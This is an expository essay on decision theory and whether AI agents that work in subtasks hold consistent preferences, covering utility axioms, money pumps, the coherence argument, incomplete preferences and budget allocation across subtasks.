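# Do trained AI agents hold consistent preferences across subtasks?

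## What would it mean for an agent's preferences to be consistent across subtasks?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking many actions, such as reading files, running code, searching the web or placing orders. It usually works through a large goal in subtasks, which are smaller parts of the job with their own local goals. An agent preparing software for release might repair one module, then another, then write the manual, all in one run. Every subtask involves trade-offs. The agent might use more computing time to get a fix, or be less thorough to finish faster, and an observer can infer a set of priorities from these choices. The agent's preferences are consistent across subtasks if one set of priorities accounts for its choices in all of them.

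Decision theory provides the terms for defining consistent preferences precisely. It is the branch of philosophy and economics that deals with how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should relate to one another. Most of its examples are about people, but its definitions apply to anything that makes choices.

### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

A preference relation describes how an agent compares pairs of options. A ≽ B means the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent (A ~ B) when both hold. A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Only the order of these numbers matters. If an agent prefers a full repair to a patch and a patch to no repair, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and the utilities 300, 2,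 1 represent its preferences equally well.

An order is too little once outcomes are uncertain, because an agent choosing between a safe patch and a risky full repair has to weigh how much better the full repair would be. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by having the agent compare lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a worked case with three holidays. Somebody ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to sit at 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, so anyone may multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them, but the relative sizes of the gaps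 stay the same. The value of a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is then its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula, for some function u, if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. An agent breaks it if it cannot rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people live to sixty" and does not regard them as equally good either.
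- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A buyer breaks it who prefers the first car to the second for its speed, the second to the third for its safety, and the third to the first for its looks.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A person breaks it who would like an extra $10 but would accept no chance of death, however small, to get it.
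- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the order unchanged. People break it when they choose a certain $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and yet choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400.

The pair of choices under independence is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

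All of the axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports continuity by noting that people who find it unreasonable in the $10 case would still cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Completeness is more contested. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires it, and *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without it. Failures of completeness are also hard to detect in practice. An agent that has to act will always pick something, so anyone who equates preference with choice will conclude that every agent's preferences are complete.

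The theorem separates preferences that fit the formula from those that do not, but it does not establish whether a capable agent's preferences must fit. The usual argument that they must is based on money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off by its own preferences.

### Behaving as if

A utility function fitted to an agent's choices describes its behaviour and need not exist inside the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about the number of lives saved. His options include a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three lives, a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred lives. If Robert saves as many lives as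 the money allows, an outsider can find a price per life such that he took the options below it and turned down those above it. If no price fits, spending the same money differently could save more people.

Robert may never think of a price for a life, and might find the idea repugnant. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between. A price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as a price of $590,000, so neither can be a fact about his psychology. Yudkowsky also notes that the result is less exact when individual options are large, since Robert may pass up a bargain that would cost twice his whole budget. He presents these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist, not as proofs.

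Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much a utility function fitted to an agent's choices reveals about the agent. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish the view that preferences and beliefs only re-describe patterns of behaviour from the view that they are states of the agent, unobserved but as real as electrons. They defend the second view for people. Their argument doesn't challenge the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which establishes which choices fit a formula but not what produced them. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg go further and deny that such theorems can establish what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are.

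With a language model, researchers can check whether preferences inferred from its choices correspond to anything inside it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two models pairs of tasks, let them choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict those utilities. On tasks outside the training set, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. This moved the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. So the fitted utility corresponds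 to something internal in both models, and in Gemma, the only model for which they report this steering result, that internal quantity also affects choice. This internal valuation can still change with the situation. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, the reverse of its usual order.

### Two modules

Robert's problem also applies to an agent with subtasks if we replace lives with bugs and dollars with compute. Suppose a coding agent has a fixed allowance of compute for repairing a program with two modules, A and B, and a bug in A matters as much as a bug in B. In module A, the agent fixes any bug that needs up to 30 units of compute and leaves any that needs 35 or more. It uses 30 units there on a single bug. In module B, it fixes bugs that need 5 units or less but leaves five bugs that need 6 units each.

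An agent's exchange rate between two goods is how much of one it gives up for a unit of the other, here compute per bug. In module A the agent behaves as if a bug were worth between 30 and 35 units of compute, and in module B between 5 and 6. Each range is consistent with every choice in its own module, so a reviewer who read only one module's log would find a sensible cut-off. But the ranges do not overlap, so no single exchange rate fits the whole run.

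The mismatch makes the agent worse off because compute in this example is a shared resource, meaning that several subtasks draw on it. If the agent moves the 30 units from module A to module B, it leaves one bug in A unfixed but fixes five more in B, so it fixes four more bugs in total with the same compute. Its original plan was therefore a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative by the agent's own preferences. People do something similar when they divide their money into labelled budgets, called mental accounts, and are reluctant to move it between them.

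The agent's choices in the example also violate transitivity, one of the four axioms, if we describe each option by the bugs it fixes and the compute it adds to the run. The agent strictly prefers a 6-unit fix to a 30-unit fix because it gets the same result with less compute. In module A, it treated a 30-unit fix as at least as good as no fix, but in module B, it preferred no fix to a 6-unit fix. Together these preferences form a cycle, which transitivity rules out. The cycle appears only when we compare choices from both modules.

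Robert's list has a real counterpart, with large gaps between prices. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected cost estimates for 587 measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median measure for controlling toxins cost $2.8 million, nearly 150 times as much. The estimates cover measures whether or not anyone paid for them, and no single administrator controls the budget for all of them. The price gap would show that an agent was inconsistent only if the agent controlled both kinds of spending and bought at the high price while refusing to buy at the low one.

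### Within a subtask, across subtasks, across contexts

An agent is consistent within a subtask if one utility function fits the choices it makes under that subtask's local goal, such as which bugs in module A to fix. Consistency across subtasks requires one utility function to fit the choices from all the subtasks of a run. The coding agent is consistent within each module but not across modules. An agent cannot be consistent across subtasks but inconsistent within one, because a function that fits all the choices also fits any part of them. A test within one subtask can therefore show that an agent is inconsistent across subtasks, but not that it is consistent across them.

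An agent's preferences can vary with context and still be consistent across the subtasks within each run. The context is the setting in which someone puts a choice to the agent, and researchers usually vary it between separate runs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked language models to make the same choices between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no surrounding task. Similarly, the coding agent could be given the same two modules once as a hobbyist's project and once as a bank's. It might trade compute for fewer bugs at one rate throughout the hobby project and at a different rate throughout the bank's. Neither run would contain a dominated plan, since the agent cannot move compute from one run to the other. Someone who paid for both runs out of one budget might still lose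 out because the rates differ.

Evidence that preferences shift with context makes it harder to assume that they stay stable across subtasks, because moving from one subtask to the next also changes some of the context, such as the kind of text the model is producing. But this evidence does not show that preferences shift between subtasks.

### Which differences count

The two-module example depends on the assumption that the bugs matter equally. Without that assumption, the agent's choices fit a single function in which a fix in module A is worth between 30 and 35 units of compute and a fix in module B is worth between 5 and 6. If module A handles payments and module B draws the icons, this is probably the right description, and the agent has wasted no compute.

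Redescribing an agent's options makes it too easy to call its preferences consistent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page from the research group AI Impacts (2021), repeats the researcher Rohin Shah's observation that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that exact history above every other. Philosophers have the same worry that, with enough freedom in describing the options, one can make any apparent violation of the axioms disappear. One response is to limit which differences between outcomes may count. Another is to accept that the theory is a way of describing agents and sets no standard that an agent could fail to meet.

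Asking whether an agent is consistent across subtasks only makes sense on the first response, because someone must decide in advance that a bug, or a dollar, counts the same in every subtask. For the coding agent, we can partially check this decision by putting a bug from module A and a bug from module B on one list, at equal cost, and seeing whether the agent favours either. If it consistently picks the bug from A, the module is plausibly something it cares about. If it treats them alike, the gap between 30 units and 6 looks like an inconsistency. The check is only partial because a joint list is itself a new setting, and an agent whose priorities depend on the setting may behave differently there than in either module.

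### What a single function would let an observer predict

As Dietrich and List describe it, an economist ordinarily attributes beliefs and preferences to someone, assumes that the person is rational, and derives what the person will do. If one utility function fitted an agent's whole run, an observer could similarly use its choices in one subtask to predict its choices in others. An observer who had watched the agent spend 30 units on a bug in module A would expect it to spend 6 on an equally important bug in module B. With the agent described above, the observer would be wrong five times in a row. The same inference matters more when the trade-off is between finishing quickly and risking a user's data, and when the subtask that nobody watched is the one with access to the data.

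An observer may still be able to predict an agent's broad preferences in a new subtask even if the rates at which it trades one outcome for another change. Across five models, Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad ranking of outcome categories held across contexts, while exchange rates between particular outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. If exchange rates change in the same way within a single run, an observer has to measure them separately in each subtask or work out which features of a subtask determine them.

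## Must a capable agent behave as if it maximises one utility function?

Several writers on AI safety have argued that it must, because any other agent will sometimes act against its own interests. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. In outline:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
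2. Advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore some utility function will fit the choices of an advanced AI agent.

According to the coherence argument, a capable agent will avoid being exploited, and an agent that avoids exploitation must behave as if it maximises expected utility. If the argument works, it also applies to the agent's choices across subtasks. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both premises. He also denies that the conclusion, as it stands, would help anyone predict what an AI system will do.

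### A money pump with three items

Money pumps are the main support for the first premise. In an example from Bales, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then the apple back for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts every offer and ends with its original apple and three pence less. A hundred rounds would cost it £3. By its own preferences, it would have been better off refusing every offer.

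A short proof shows that, in general, an agent that nobody can pump will not pay for every swap in a cycle. Let P(x, y) be the most that the agent would pay to swap x for y, which is negative if it would need compensation. Nobody can pump the agent if no series of swaps leading back to the starting item has a positive total price. In that case, if P(apple, banana) and P(banana, carrot) are both positive, P(carrot, apple) must be negative, since otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero. The proof assumes that the agent has a price for every swap and that its prices stay the same over time.

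An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this pump. It knows that if it accepts the carrot, it will then pay to get the apple back and end up three pence down. If a refusal ends the trading, it does better to stop at the banana, one penny down. An agent that loses money only because it could not foresee the next offer may lack knowledge rather than have faulty preferences, so philosophers try to build pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. According to Bales, there are now such pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, which Johan Gustafsson sets out in a 2022 book.

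### What the theorems establish

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem cited by advocates of the coherence argument establishes that agents without a utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies, although these advocates often write as if one did.

Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, though Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. None of the three involves trades or losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, because someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss. But these arguments, like Cox's theorem, constrain only beliefs.

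The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must behave as if it maximises one utility function. According to the theorem, a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on observations) avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to think that an agent without such preferences will lose anything.

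One reply is that no plain English summary lists all of a theorem's assumptions, and that the claim was always shorthand for one about agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley and his critics largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about how serious the omission was. Some of the critics have their own reservation about the coherence argument. They say the theorems do not show that an AI system will have preferences about outcomes at all, which needs a separate argument.

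The omission looks serious for an agent with subtasks. Completeness covers pairs of options whose benefits come from different subtasks, such as a faster program and a clearer manual, and an agent trained to do each job well might have no settled preference between them. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. In the nearest equivalent, which Bales describes, an agent that violates continuity in a certain way will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This seems odd, but the agent gets something for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. Bales thinks a capable system might well behave like this, for example if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. One could keep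 continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a formal model without it, though he expects we may learn little about behaviour from a model with fewer axioms.

### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Indifference and a missing preference look the same in a single choice, but we can distinguish them by slightly improving one of the options. Someone indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer whichever comes with an extra penny. Someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in medicine will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds a penny to its offer, which means their preferences are incomplete.

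Suppose an agent is improving a piece of software. Option A is a program that runs 10% faster, A− is a program that runs 9% faster, and B is a clearer manual. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. If it has A and is offered a swap for B, it may accept, because its preferences don't rule this out. If it is then offered a swap of B for A−, it may accept for the same reason. It would end with A− when it could have kept A, which is a dominated result.

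But this agent's preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. It could refuse either one without acting against any preference, whereas the agent with the fruit strictly preferred each item to the one it gave up. Thornley points out that this agent can avoid the loss with a simple rule: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it refuses A− and keeps the manual.

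The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. To do that, the rule would have to forbid some option X, because X is worse than an option R that the agent turned down earlier, and leave only options worse than X. By transitivity, those options would also be worse than R. The agent would then have given up R to reach a point where every option was worse than R, and an agent that looks ahead would not have done that.

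To follow the rule, the agent must remember which options it has turned down. Whether it will swap B for A− depends on whether it turned down A earlier, so an observer who sees only the last choice cannot predict what the agent will do. An agent that passes the result of one subtask to the next without a record of the options it rejected cannot apply the rule across the two. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but he leaves the question open.

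### Committees and contracts

The researcher John Wentworth has modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function and can veto any change that would lower its utility. When the members disagree, the committee keeps what it has. For any incomplete preferences over finitely many options, some committee of this kind can reproduce them, as long as they contain no cycles. Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader maximises a utility function, but the market as a whole may not, because its behaviour depends on how earlier trades have distributed wealth among the traders. He concluded that a system could waste nothing even if it had no utility function.

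He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee like this usually has something to gain by completing its preferences. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

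Suppose John and David share a pizza and are occasionally offered a randomly chosen replacement, which they accept only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function that treats a missing preference as indifference fits these choices, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

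Before the offers begin, the two can sign a contract. John agrees to give up his veto on mushroom-to-anchovy swaps with some probability, and David agrees to give up his on anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps with another. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose the vetoes would have left them with mushroom 40% of the time, pepperoni 20% and anchovy 40%, and the contract changes this to mushroom 30%, pepperoni 30% and anchovy 40%. Pepperoni has replaced mushroom in a tenth of cases, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.1.

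Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any case in which the system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The software agent above has such a trio in A, A− and B. If a system has no such trio, a utility function can represent its preferences. So a system that can bind itself in advance has a reason to keep completing its preferences until a single utility function fits them.

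They present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. One is that John and David ignore the future when they respond to offers but plan carefully when they write the contract. This could still be realistic if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance and the agent then applies them without looking ahead. Another is that the argument assumes both people expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often each swap will come up, there may be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive, though a bet between them might help.

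### Planning without a complete ranking

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies by formalising the idea of refusing any option worse than an earlier one. His agent chooses between plans that specify what it will do in every situation that might arise. It sets aside any plan strictly worse than another available plan, then any strictly worse than a plan it could have followed earlier, and may pick freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent that looks ahead and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he extends the result to uncertain outcomes.

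He also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down limits what it may choose later. He argues that this does not happen when the agent knows which choices lie ahead. It can happen when the agent discovers options it had not thought of, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then the agent can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are groups, however many choices it faces. For the software agent, A and A− form one group and B another, so at least two options always remain open, the faster program and the manual.

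In his reply to Petersen, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so its preferences are in effect completed immediately. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference. An agent offered A, a slightly better version of A, and B may take B today and the better version of A tomorrow, and a strict preference for B would not explain both choices.

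Part of the disagreement is about what an agent does with two options it cannot rank. John and David refuse to swap one for the other, while Petersen's agent may take either. If his agent had mushroom and knew it would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it could accept both swaps and end with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. So the loss in the pizza example comes from combining incomplete preferences with refusing unranked swaps and not looking ahead.

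The rest of the disagreement matters less than it appears for an agent with subtasks. If the agent plans a whole run in advance and keeps to the plan, both sides expect its choices within that run to look largely consistent. They disagree about whether that consistency is evidence of what the agent would do in another run. Petersen's theorems don't imply such consistency for an agent that starts each subtask without an overall plan.

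### Would a capable agent avoid every loss?

The coherence argument also depends on advanced AI agents avoiding dominated strategies. They might be expected to do so because developers put great effort into making their systems competent, less capable systems fall out of use, and AI will probably help to improve later systems. Giving away money for nothing is a form of incompetence, so these pressures should remove it. Bales agrees that they make agents less likely to pursue dominated strategies but doubts that they eliminate such behaviour entirely.

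Bales starts with organisations that are open to money pumps despite facing strong competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. Each has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other advantages. Bales admits that this kind of evidence is far from decisive, but the comparison is useful for an agent with subtasks because it shows that consistent parts can produce an inconsistent whole.

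Being immune to money pumps is also less beneficial than it looks. An agent loses money to a pump only if somebody knows about the inconsistency in its preferences, wants to profit from it and has access to the goods involved. Such a person can often profit in ways that don't require the victim's preferences to be incoherent, such as by giving false information or by knowing more about the market. An AI system may be more exposed than a company, since an adversary could get hold of its code, as Bales notes, and could then test sequences of offers in private. He leaves open how much difference this makes.

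Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into something more useful, such as making the agent better at financial reasoning. Deciding exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, although approximations may be feasible. And an agent with inconsistent preferences may have reason not to make its successor consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, even though the original agent considers A worse.

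Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He finds it more plausible that AI systems will come to approximate expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often face and where others are likely to exploit them. If he is right, an agent should make more consistent trade-offs across two subtasks that regularly appear together than across two it rarely combines.

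### Any behaviour maximises something

The triviality objection is that the coherence argument's conclusion might be empty even if it were true, because, as Shah observes, any history of behaviour fits some utility function. A robot that only lies on the floor and twitches maximises a function that is 1 for the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 for every other history.

The trades also no longer count as a money pump if we give the agent a suitable utility function. Bales points out that the agent with the fruit might value a banana more than an apple at the time of the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. On this description, it paid three pence for three things it wanted. Such a description is sometimes correct, as it is for a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home.

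We can get predictions from expected utility theory only if we limit what utility can depend on. Bales suggests studying the goals that current training methods tend to produce, or assuming that an AI system's utility function will be fairly simple. Either way, much of the prediction will come from what we know about the system's goals, and less from the claim that it maximises expected utility.

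For subtasks, the limit that matters is whether utility can depend on the subtask in which something happens. Suppose an agent gets x₁ units of some good in one subtask and x₂ in another, and spends c₁ and c₂ dollars on them. One possible utility function is

U = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − (c₁ + c₂)

The agent will pay up to a₁ dollars for a unit in one subtask and up to a₂ dollars in the other. No trader can use it as a money pump, however far apart these rates are. Its preferences are inconsistent across subtasks only if its utility has to depend on the total, x₁ + x₂. The theorems don't imply this requirement, so it has to come from evidence about what the agent values or from the people whose money it spends.

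### A pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021) responds to the triviality objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by arguing that an agent is not coherent just because an outsider can describe its behaviour as coherent. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or to the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably move once the couple settles the argument. An agent's preferences can conflict in the same way, and resolving the conflict may change what it does.

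She gives the example of an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for evening access when it could have had a basic membership for $5. Someone could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant just wants a membership, preferably a better one, and money for its user, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own preferences and has a reason to change.

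Grace describes three ways such waste could make agents more coherent. An agent might notice the waste and revise its preferences, its makers might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones. If an agent is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will more likely settle on about twelve than come to value some elaborate sequence of trades.

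None of this guarantees coherence, and Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the inconsistent pair of choices in the Allais paradox. She is also unsure whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. An agent that will always swap an apple for $1 and $2 for an apple can get from almost any combination of apples and dollars to almost any other by swaps it considers fair. It is unclear why the agent should treat the lost money as a reason to change but not treat its approval of the swaps as a reason to stay as it is. Makers and competitors avoid this difficulty because they judge the agent by their own standards.

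In another of her examples, an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If it really cares about the day, its preferences are coherent and it has no reason of its own to change them. But its owner may not care about the day. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better, and the owner has a reason to change the agent. Likewise, an agent may coherently value a dollar differently in each subtask, and the pressure to change would then come from the person who supplies the dollars.

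### Trades between subtasks

A money pump can work across subtasks only if trades connect them. Suppose an agent rents computing power first to test a program and then to produce its manual. The user cares only about the total bill and the finishing time. During testing, the agent pays an extra $50 to get results an hour sooner. While producing the manual, it accepts a $10 discount to get results an hour later. The work finishes when it would have with standard service throughout, but costs $40 more.

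This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the agent. The provider only needs to offer everyone an express service and an economy service. Bales allows that ordinary events can cause such losses, but he thinks they justify only a limited immunity that is likely to develop anyway. An adversary would be a greater threat, because it could look for inconsistencies that the agent's normal work never reveals.

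Without the economy service, the agent could not sell back the hour it had bought, so the provider could not profit from the difference between the agent's two rates. The provider also could not profit from it if the user had given each subtask a separate budget and deadline and did not care about the totals. In both cases, the agent would lose nothing through exploitation, however far apart its rates were.

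It may still waste a shared resource, as the agent repairing two modules did. Suppose the provider has no economy service but would have delivered the manual an hour sooner for $12. The agent declines because it values an hour at only $10 in that subtask, although it has already paid $50 to save an hour of testing. Paying for the faster manual and using the standard testing service would have given the same finishing time for $38 less. The agent loses the $38 because it decided about the two hours separately, although both counted towards the same deadline and bill. It does so without being led through a cycle of trades, and it makes each purchase only once.

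## When does deciding one subtask at a time cost anything?

The agent that rented computing power lost $38 by deciding on each subtask separately. But an agent can decide this way and lose nothing, even when two subtasks draw on one budget, if it puts the same, correct value on each unit of the budget in both. Whether it loses anything depends on how the subtasks' results combine and on what the agent knows when it makes each choice.

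### Narrow and broad bracketing

Economists call the way someone groups choices *bracketing*. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, define two extremes for an agent that picks X from one set of options and Y from another and cares only about the total, X + Y. The agent brackets broadly if the total it chooses depends only on which totals are possible, not on how the options are split between the two sets. It brackets narrowly if its choice from each set doesn't depend on what the other set contains.

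Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, add the requirement that one utility function u applies throughout. Their narrow bracketer maximises u(X) in one choice and u(Y) in the other, as if each were the whole outcome, while their broad bracketer maximises u(X + Y). They also allow for agents in between, which choose X to maximise

αu(X) + (1 − α)u(X + Y)

where α is 1 for a fully narrow bracketer and 0 for a fully broad one.

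The added requirement changes whether the coding agent with two modules counts as bracketing narrowly. If we treat each repair as a separate choice, the agent brackets narrowly in Fallucchi and Kaufmann's sense, because it never looks at the other repairs. It doesn't bracket narrowly in Ellis and Freeman's sense, because no single function that favours saving compute would make it accept a 30-unit repair and refuse an equally useful 6-unit one. So an agent that decides each subtask separately can go wrong by applying different priorities in different subtasks, or by applying the same priorities everywhere and overlooking how the results combine.

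Results combine in the simplest way when utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each subtask:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Each term of an additively separable function can have any shape, so returns may diminish within a subtask, but the result of one subtask cannot change how much a result in another is worth. Suppose one subtask saves data in format a or b, another reads only format a or only format b, and the work is worth 10 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. If the function u were additively separable, u(a, a) + u(b, b) would equal u(a, b) + u(b, a), but the sums are 20 and 0. The better format for each subtask depends on which one the other uses, so the agent cannot reliably choose well by considering each subtask alone.

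### One budget, one price

Suppose a research agent has 100 units of compute for searching the literature and analysing data. Spending x units on the search is worth √x, and spending y units on the analysis is worth 2√y. The agent wants to

maximise √x + 2√y, subject to x + y = 100.

Returns diminish in both subtasks, so the agent should move compute to the subtask where the next unit adds more value, until the next unit would add the same to either. A small amount of extra compute adds 1/(2√x) per unit to the search and 1/√y per unit to the analysis. These are equal when y = 4x, which gives x = 20 and y = 80. This split is worth √20 + 2√80, or about 22.36, compared with about 21.21 for an even split.

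At the optimum, each extra unit of compute adds p = 1/√80, or about 0.112, in either subtask. Suppose two copies of the agent handle the subtasks without knowing about each other, and each subtracts p from its subtask's value for every unit of compute it uses. The copy doing the search maximises √x − px, so it uses 1/(4p²) = 20 units. The copy doing the analysis maximises 2√y − py, so it uses 1/p² = 80 units. This is the joint optimum. Consistency therefore requires the copies to use the same p, but not to plan together.

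Somebody still has to find the right price, which depends on both subtasks. If there were no analysis to do, the agent would spend all 100 units on the search, and the right price would be 0.05, the value added by an extra unit there. A coordinator can find the price by trial and error without knowing what either subtask involves, by raising it when the copies ask for more than 100 units in total and lowering it when they ask for less. At a price of 0.1, they ask for 25 and 100 units, which is too much. At 0.125, they ask for 16 and 64, which leaves 20 units unused but divides the other 80 in the best possible way. The wrong shared price can waste part of the budget or exceed it, but the trade-offs between the subtasks remain consistent.

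This method relies on diminishing returns. If each subtask needed all 100 units and was worth 10 when finished, both copies would request the whole budget at any price below 0.1, and neither would request anything above it. At exactly 0.1 they would be indifferent, so someone would have to choose which copy gets the budget. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the hospital administrator, that a single price describes good spending less precisely when individual purchases are large. A price for compute also cannot help copies working on different subtasks choose the same file format.

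### What different prices cost

If the copies use different prices, they misallocate compute even when they spend exactly 100 units. The table shows how much value they lose in the research example, depending on the ratio of the price used in the search to the price used in the analysis.

| Search price ÷ analysis price | Units for search | Units for analysis | Value | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
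| 1 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 22.36 | none |
| 1.1 | 17.1 | 82.9 | 22.35 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 21.83 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 21.21 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 20.47 | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 96.2 | 3.8 | 13.73 | 38.6% |

A 10% difference in price reduces the value by less than a thousandth, because the misplaced units are worth almost as much where they are as where they should be. A tenfold difference reduces it by 8% if the search gets too few units and by 39% if the analysis does. Grace argued that waste pressures agents to become coherent. In this example, that pressure would be very weak for small inconsistencies, and a developer who looked only at performance might never notice them.

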